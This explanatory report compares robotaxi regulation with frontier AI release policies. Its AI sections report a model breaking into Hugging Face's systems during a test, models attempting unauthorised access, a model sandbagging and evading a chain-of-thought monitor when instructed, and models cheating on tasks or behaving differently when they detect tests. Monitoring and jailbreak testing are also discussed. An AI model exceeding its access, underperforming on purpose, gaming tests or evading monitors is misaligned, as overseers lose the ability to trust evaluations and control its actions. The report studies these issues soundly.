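Texas law from 2017 stopped cities from regulating self-driving cars and required no state permit. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas DMV since late May 2026 to run driverless cars commercially. A company must certify that its cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails, and it must give the state a plan for police and firefighters. Texas officials don't assess how the company decided that its cars were ready, but they can now take the authorisation away, a power they lacked when Tesla began driverless rides.

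Arizona wrote the approach of its 2018 order into law in 2021. A company files a written statement with assurances similar to those in the order, and a robotaxi service also needs the state's ordinary ride-hailing permit. The statute doesn't require the expert review of crash risks that the NTSB recommended after Herzberg's death. Driverless trucks have since revived the argument over how much states should require. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reported public wariness and litigation as the trucks move from testing to deployment.

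Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* argues that states compete for companies by loosening their rules, so the weakest rules become the national minimum. Tesla's choice of Texas and Florida fits this argument. But Waymo provides 1.5 million driverless rides a month in California, which suggests that strict permit requirements don't have to keep a capable company out.

### Britain's statutory standard

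Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can legally drive itself in Great Britain only if the government has authorised it as able to travel "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles for making that judgement, and the principles must require authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

This is a stricter human benchmark than the average driver, but it is not a number, so officials will have to decide what evidence satisfies it. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and until then nobody can know how demanding the benchmark is in practice.

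The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have a company responsible for it. That company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide. Inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame.

### Self-certification and recall

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, the standards mostly assume a human driver.

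NHTSA's standards cover equipment rather than driving partly because Congress requires the agency to write them in objective terms. A braking distance is easier to define objectively than whether a driving system is ready. NHTSA now wants tests of driving itself. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Bloomberg that it would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and ways to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, and wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether they comply. The drawback of that certainty is that engineers can train a system to pass a known set of tests.

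Until then, NHTSA mostly acts after something goes wrong. It can demand documents, investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, although companies usually recall vehicles themselves before NHTSA orders them to. It doesn't issue driverless permits, so it can't suspend them. To force a recall, it has to make a case that a defect exists and let the manufacturer respond. The manufacturer can then fight the order in court.

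California's DMV acted much faster than NHTSA. It barred Waymo from freeways two days after the last three closed-lane incidents, while NHTSA began investigating Waymo's school-bus violations in October 2025 and was still asking 13 months later whether the remedy had worked. But a recall covers the whole country, and the DMV's order applied only in California. Waymo chose to pause freeway driving elsewhere.

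### What the crash reports contain

NHTSA learns of most robotaxi crashes through an order it first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named companies. They must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and if the crash meets one of these tests:

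| Deadline | What triggers a report |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or any impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| The 15th of the following month | Less serious crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the robotaxi hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved |

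A company must report a crash even if its robotaxi touched nothing, such as when the robotaxi brakes sharply and causes two other cars to collide. A news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting deadline running, even if the company hasn't confirmed the facts. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. They now have five days and file updates only when they learn something materially new. The longer deadline may produce fuller first reports, but the rest of the fleet keeps driving with the same software in the meantime. The new $1,000 property-damage threshold also excludes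 many cases where another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, so a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 doesn't show that robotaxis became safer.

The counts aren't crash rates either, because the order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size. If one company reports 300 crashes after driving 100 million miles and another reports 20 after driving 2 million, the first has 3 crashes per million miles and the second has 10. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, adds that companies with better sensors and data links may report more crashes because they find out about more of them.

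In May 2026, NHTSA refused requests to collect mileage and near misses under its crash-reporting order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning tool for finding defects that doesn't support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says mileage would add to companies' burden. Burden is a reasonable concern for near misses, which are numerous and hard to define, but a poor reason to leave out mileage. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated driving systems each year. If each spent two hours on a quarterly mileage report, the total would be 536 hours a year, less than 3% of the 19,208 hours that NHTSA already expects the order to take.

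Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. Tesla requested this for all its descriptions until May 2026. While a description is confidential, NHTSA can't share it even with state governments, so a state relying on the federal reports would have known that Tesla's cars had crashed but not how.

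### An investigator that can't give orders

The NTSB can only investigate and recommend. After the Tempe crash, it asked the recipients of its recommendations to respond within 90 days, but they were free to reject the advice. In 2019 the board recommended that NHTSA make safety self-assessments compulsory, which NHTSA still hasn't done. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA also dropped AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, in 2026.

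Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could investigate the department's agencies independently. A regulator that approved a car, or decided not to review it, has a reason to blame the driver. The NTSB had no part in allowing Uber's tests in Tempe, and it criticised Arizona and NHTSA as well as Uber. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies somewhat less reason to withhold information from investigators.

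The National Transportation Safety Board must investigate every civil aviation accident, but it investigates only selected road crashes. After Cruise's crash, the public had to rely mainly on investigators Cruise had hired.

### What is Congress considering?

In February 2026 a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, one of its sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it amid disputes over state powers and safety data. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), the bill would override state laws on automated vehicles, which could end the permits that let California act against Cruise and Waymo.

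*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would also require a safety case for each version of a driving system before a manufacturer could sell it or put it into interstate commerce. The manufacturer would choose its own acceptance criteria and hand over the safety case only if NHTSA asked for it, so a company could launch before anyone in government had read it. The bill would also require quarterly mileage reports, which would fix the biggest gap in the crash data, but it would give companies at least 30 days to report even a fatal crash.

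Oddly, the optional parts of the safety case include the company's safety management system, its checks on software updates and its monitoring of cars in service. Uber had no safety management system, and Waymo's cars repeated errors after updates that the company had expected to work. A safety case without these parts would describe the car but omit much of what went wrong at both companies.

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told the House in January that an earlier draft would allow commercial deployment without public notice or "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" (Brooks, 2026). The February text doesn't address that complaint.

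A bill on self-driving trucks has wider support. In May, the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which would require manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a self-driving truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The government would have two years to write the standard, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The full House had not voted by mid-June. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed national procedures for robotaxis at fires, crashes and road closures, according to Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

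### Approval first, or reporting and recall?

Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on automated transport for decades, wants regulators to approve a safety case before deployment. He writes in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that American drivers have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours of driving, or 411 years of nonstop driving. Complex software rarely runs that long without a serious failure. He also cites Cruise, which lacked a chief safety officer and an effective safety management system, as evidence that companies won't necessarily adopt these safeguards unless they have to.

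His figures also show that test mileage can't settle whether to approve a launch, so the regulator has to rely on the company's reasoning. Supporters of lighter rules add Kalra and Groves's argument that delay leads to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's record on city streets makes that argument stronger than it was in 2017, but only for companies with a similar record.

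California's approval process did not catch the weakness in how Cruise's cars behaved after a collision. Cruise had every permit it needed, and the CPUC had widened its service 53 days before the October crash. But because Cruise depended on a permit, the DMV could take its driverless cars off the road in a day. That power seems the best practical argument for permits, even if the first review is weak.

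Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, is more concerned that companies repeat each other's failures. Eight months after Cruise's car dragged a woman, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along five parked cars. Recall law treats each of these as one manufacturer's defect. He proposes that NHTSA borrow from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can order every airline to correct an unsafe condition:

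- A common set of categories for incidents would let investigators compare companies.
- When one company's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, NHTSA could order all the others to test for it and prove by a deadline that they had fixed it.
- Companies would report remote takeovers, sensor failures and emergency braking as well as crashes.
- Independent analysts would publish studies of the most important incidents.

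Under such a system, NHTSA could have required every robotaxi company in late 2023 to show that its cars stay put after hitting someone, without specifying how to write the software.

His evidence from aviation is good but overstated. He reports that fatal accidents fell from 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s, and says flying has become another 1,000 times safer since. But by his own count, US airlines had passenger deaths in five of the last 15 years. They fly roughly 8 billion miles a year, so even one fatal accident in each of those five years would average about 0.004 per 100 million miles over the 15 years, which is about 25 times safer than in the 1970s. Some of the improvement also came from better engines and navigation. And the FAA certifies an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, so aviation's record can't show that learning from accidents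 is enough without prior approval.

Either approach needs people to do the checking. Bauranov reports that NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

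## How do AI developers decide to release a frontier model?

No American statute requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own release policies. Each policy names capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. As at Waymo, specialists test the system and write reports, and senior staff decide. OpenAI discloses more about its tests than Waymo does, publishing many of its scores and pass marks.

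### OpenAI's policy

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model helps someone with basic training create a known threat | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
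| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | It is worth as much as a capable mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | It fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running |

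If a model rates High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. A High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security. If a model rates Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must also halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

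Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which recommends what to do. The company's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Most tests have an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a concerning level of capability. One biology test has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its newest model in September, gives an indicative threshold of 31% for this test, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%. The advisory group can still reach a different conclusion than the score suggests after looking at all the evidence.

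The weak point in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which has no number attached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, says its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The critique also describes the new version as clearer than the old one and welcomes its attention to misaligned models (ones that act against their developer's intentions) inside the company.

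OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) presented this as part of a general loosening, because OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk". That comparison is a little unfair, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the High and Critical levels describe what a model can do without them. But the clause about rivals does loosen the policy, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in the same revision.

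### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has moved further from its original promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required Anthropic to have specific safeguards in place for each level of capability, and to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned most of that scheme into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept for itself a roadmap of safety goals and a duty to publish risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Under an appendix, some commitments depend on what competitors do.

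Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth revision in under five months, but its overall structure has not changed. The thresholds in version 3 cover help with known and new chemical or biological weapons, models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and models that greatly speed up research. Since version 2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have had the final say on releases.

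The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, and that outsiders can learn more from a public risk report than from a level number. Anthropic (2026) described the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But outsiders could hold the company to a promise to pause, whereas a risk report leaves the company to argue that its own model is acceptable. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report in August 2026 that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards laid out in the report.

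### Google DeepMind's policy

The current version (3.1) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, uses Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could cause severe harm without further safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for misaligned models and automated AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions the previous September and added a step for explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The April version added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

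An internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. On paper, this is the closest of the three to Waymo's procedure. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement overall, particularly its higher security standard, but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. Google also leaves itself some room on security by noting that its measures are fully beneficial only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

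All three companies can rewrite these documents without anyone's permission, but a California law known as SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publicly explain any material change within 30 days.

### How OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any area. The best evidence for the rating came from attacks on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised it without contributing ideas. In 29 hours it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

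Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that failure to argue for a High rating, but it chose a rating that would be more burdensome for the company.

The framework then required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards adequate for a Critical model, and the framework contained no standard for those safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

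| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
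| 3 September | Released Astra |

In the first of these announcements, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The two-week pause began because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that followed. Automated classifiers pass suspicious activity to more powerful investigating systems, which page staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as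 the activity it covered.

OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter rules. That is a defensible reading of "halt further development", since the company was specifying new controls as it went, but not the most natural one. More seriously, OpenAI wrote its standard for a Critical model after it had one waiting for release, and 25 days after the first announcement it judged that it had met the standard. Koessler and colleagues recommend fixing the acceptable risk in advance to prevent this. OpenAI has published a list of measures and test results, but no score that would have kept Astra off the market.

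### What did the safeguards have to stop?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies two ways the model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack something, or it could take an unauthorised action on its own.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous answers, and planned to restrict or ban suspicious accounts. It then tested the refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in one set, up from 59% for Sol, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and this test left out the classifiers and account checks, so the calculation mainly illustrates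 why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. Four outside firms attacked the model with its other safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

OpenAI relied first on training and then on monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in and added nearby security systems as tempting targets. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. For public use, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and actions and can pause or end a task. Because the monitor runs alongside the work instead of approving each step, a harmful action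 can happen before it intervenes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitor might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

A capability threshold works only if the tests show what the model can do. In an experiment described in the system card, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra deceived the monitor only when told to, and it behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. The result doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical cyber rating, because a model can't fake a successful attack by underperforming. The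 concern is with ratings where a low score was reassuring, such as self-improvement, in which OpenAI placed Astra below High.

Outside checks were also incomplete at launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time and could not finish testing how the model behaves as an agent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership based their decision on an internal report that is fuller than the summary available to the public.

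Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of OpenAI's safety framework dated to 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

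### One model, different permissions

OpenAI gave customers different levels of access to Astra. It initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for security professionals whose identity or organisation it has checked. When asked to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In a separate, broader test of advanced cyber work, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests with Daybreak Blue, because much of that work lay outside what the programme allows.

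On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with a different level of access for each (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A hospital laboratory studying a dangerous virus may need answers that Anthropic would not want to give an anonymous customer. Applying the same rules to both would either obstruct the laboratory or give those answers to people who might misuse them.

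This makes the release threshold similar to an operational design domain. The developer asks for whom the model is safe, for what work and with which protections. This approach is sensible for a technology that helps defenders and attackers in much the same way, and it lets a company widen access in stages.

The arrangement also moves part of the risk from the model to the vetting. A criminal who takes over an approved researcher's account gets the researcher's permissions, and OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it planned for. Separate products also don't help much if someone steals the model itself. A thief who copied the files behind Fable would also have the files behind Mythos, without the classifiers and account checks that Anthropic or OpenAI can run on its own computers. The policies therefore pair limits on access with security requirements.

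### A threshold that Anthropic met on expectation

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met this threshold. It based the finding on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

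METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had published its own estimate five days earlier. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

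Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice here. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company that waits for proof may have more advanced models by the time it finishes measuring. Robotaxi companies seldom have this problem, because their cars don't help design the next ones.

But the finding constrained Anthropic much less than OpenAI's Critical rating was meant to constrain OpenAI. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before the filing and kept it on sale afterwards. Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, such a finding mainly obliges the company to argue more strongly in its risk reports that it has the danger under control, and to let outsiders review that argument. Because the best evidence is redacted, most readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgment.

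### The American government's part

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that what followed resembled licensing.

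On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls (rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

These episodes show that the government can delay a frontier model or take one off the market. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to treat a "voluntary" request as an order. That may be useful if officials spot a danger the company missed. But outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). By contrast, when the California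 DMV barred Waymo from freeways, it publicly explained why and what Waymo had to show to return.

Next, on 29 September, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. The value of these audits, like Waymo's, depends largely on whether the auditors judge the risk itself or only check that the company followed its own procedures.

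### What the EU asks for before release

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, a signatory must write a safety framework, define in advance which risks it will accept, test the model against those criteria, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision, normally by the time the model goes on sale. OpenAI covers its European and Californian duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and warns that the definition of catastrophic risk there may differ from the one in its Preparedness Framework.

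The developer still chooses its own criteria, and the AI Office does not approve the model before release. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

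## Where does the comparison with robotaxis break down?

A robotaxi company and an AI developer can both set targets, test against them and ask senior staff to approve the release, yet end up with evidence of very different quality. Two works that directly compare the fields disagree about how much carries over from robotaxis to AI.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who had recently been senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made the case for a close match in 2023, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that language models and driving software work on the same principles, because both use statistics to guess what comes next. She drew five conclusions:

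- Automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors.
- Nobody can easily predict how a learned system will fail.
- A system that estimates probabilities doesn't exercise judgement when information is missing.
- Developers must keep updating their systems as the world changes.
- Automated systems affect everything around them, as when stopped cars block fire engines.

Cummings wanted agencies to set operating boundaries for AI and issue permits, but opposed a ban or even a pause. In her essay, she doubted whether driverless cars would be safer than human drivers, but Waymo's record on city streets has since removed much of the reason for that doubt. She also wrote that "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you", which understates the harm a model might do if it can break into a hardened operating system.

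McDermid, Jia and Habli are more cautious in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", assessing a product in the setting where people will use it, while AI developers work "upstream", assessing what a general model can do before anyone knows what it will be used for. The researchers conclude that the downstream approach is still relevant but has to adapt. For example, they would have a shipping regulator judge an AI voyage planner, while a national AI regulator dealt with direct uses of general models, such as influencing elections. Their view is the better guide to what robotaxis can teach, because most robotaxi evidence comes from a known context, and a frontier model's developer has to assess the model without one.

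### Exposure

Miles are a useful unit because next month's driving will mostly resemble last month's, so Waymo can limit expected harm by capping its mileage. An AI developer can count conversations, tasks or hours of work, but one request for help attacking a water company could lead to far more harm than a million requests for recipes. Capping the number of conversations would do little to limit the harm if a single conversation could cause most of it.

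McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreak tests have shown success rates in the tens of percent. Whether that gap matters depends on how the model is used. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem is harmless however often it works. McDermid and colleagues have found that even an electric motor is hard to assess without knowing whether a car will have one on the rear axle or one at each wheel, and a frontier model has far more possible uses.

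However, miles are less uniform than they look, and for errors such as passing stopped school buses, failures per encounter are a better measure than failures per mile. A developer can likewise measure how many of 1,000 varied attempts to get help with ransomware succeed. It is much less able to estimate how many people will try next month or how skilled they will be.

### The human benchmark

Many uses of a model have a human benchmark, but the attacks that release policies are mainly about do not. A developer could compare a model's legal errors with a lawyer's, or the security flaws in its code with a programmer's. For attacks, the developer would have to estimate how many would happen without the model, and a new kind of attack has no past cases to count.

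If nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 50 years, the yearly rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule. It could also be 0.1%, so even years of selling a model would not show whether it had raised the rate by one percentage point.

Developers therefore describe these risks in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model "low", up from "very low", after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain. The change is candid, but readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

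### Severity

A robotaxi fleet that killed ten people a year would cause the same expected number of deaths as a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling an attack that killed 10,000. After ten years, the fleet would have killed about 100 people, and investigators would know a lot about why. There would be a 99% chance that the model had caused no deaths, in which case its developer could truthfully advertise a perfect record.

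Robotaxi companies have learned much from incidents. Cruise changed its software within a month of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian, and Uber rewrote the rules for its test drives after Herzberg's death. Even with cars, people get hurt when companies learn this way, and the approach is unsuitable for a harm that society can't tolerate even once. A hacked fleet could also hurt many people at once, but the number of cars would limit the damage.

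Severe failures may still have smaller precursors that developers can learn from before a disaster. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after a model broke into Hugging Face's systems. To make such learning systematic, McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each activation of a safeguard as an incident, which gives the developer events frequent enough to measure. Their suggestion addresses a problem with Google DeepMind's proposed safety case, which would keep incidents below a set number. Such a limit makes little sense if one incident is a catastrophe.

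The miss rates of layered safeguards multiply only if the safeguards fail independently. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in 100, together they miss one in a million. If the same attacks get past all three, together they still miss one in 100.

### Deliberate attack

Most dangers on the road arise by chance, and crash statistics depend on this, though Waymo also considers people who want the car to fail when it reviews cybersecurity and foreseeable misuse before a release. A fault that occurs by chance once in ten million situations may never appear in a test fleet. But an attacker who finds an equally rare fault in a model can trigger it every time and tell others how. A long record without incidents is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for the model than for the car.

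Deliberate misuse also changes what counts as a failure. Better driving usually makes a car safer, but a model that writes better attack code may be more dangerous even though it does what its user asked.

Developers that run a model on their own computers have one advantage over robotaxi companies. They can watch for attempts at misuse and ban the people responsible, whereas Waymo can't ban a reckless driver from the road.

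### Does the model know it is being tested?

Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could detect when they were being evaluated (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026). In some runs of a web-search test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers (Anthropic, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, 2026). Decrypting the answers would make a model look more capable than it is, but the greater worry for a release decision is a model that looks safer than it is.

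*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment on a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and the author calls it tentative.

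Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence of how common this awareness is, but not of its effect. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

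It can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real work. Just telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured, correctly or not, changed the results a lot. That may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark was for.

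Cars can behave differently in tests too. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, whereas a language model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. Developers can reduce the problem by also studying real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use before a wider release resembles robotaxi companies' use of safety drivers, which seems the most transferable part of their testing.

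### Weights that nobody can recall

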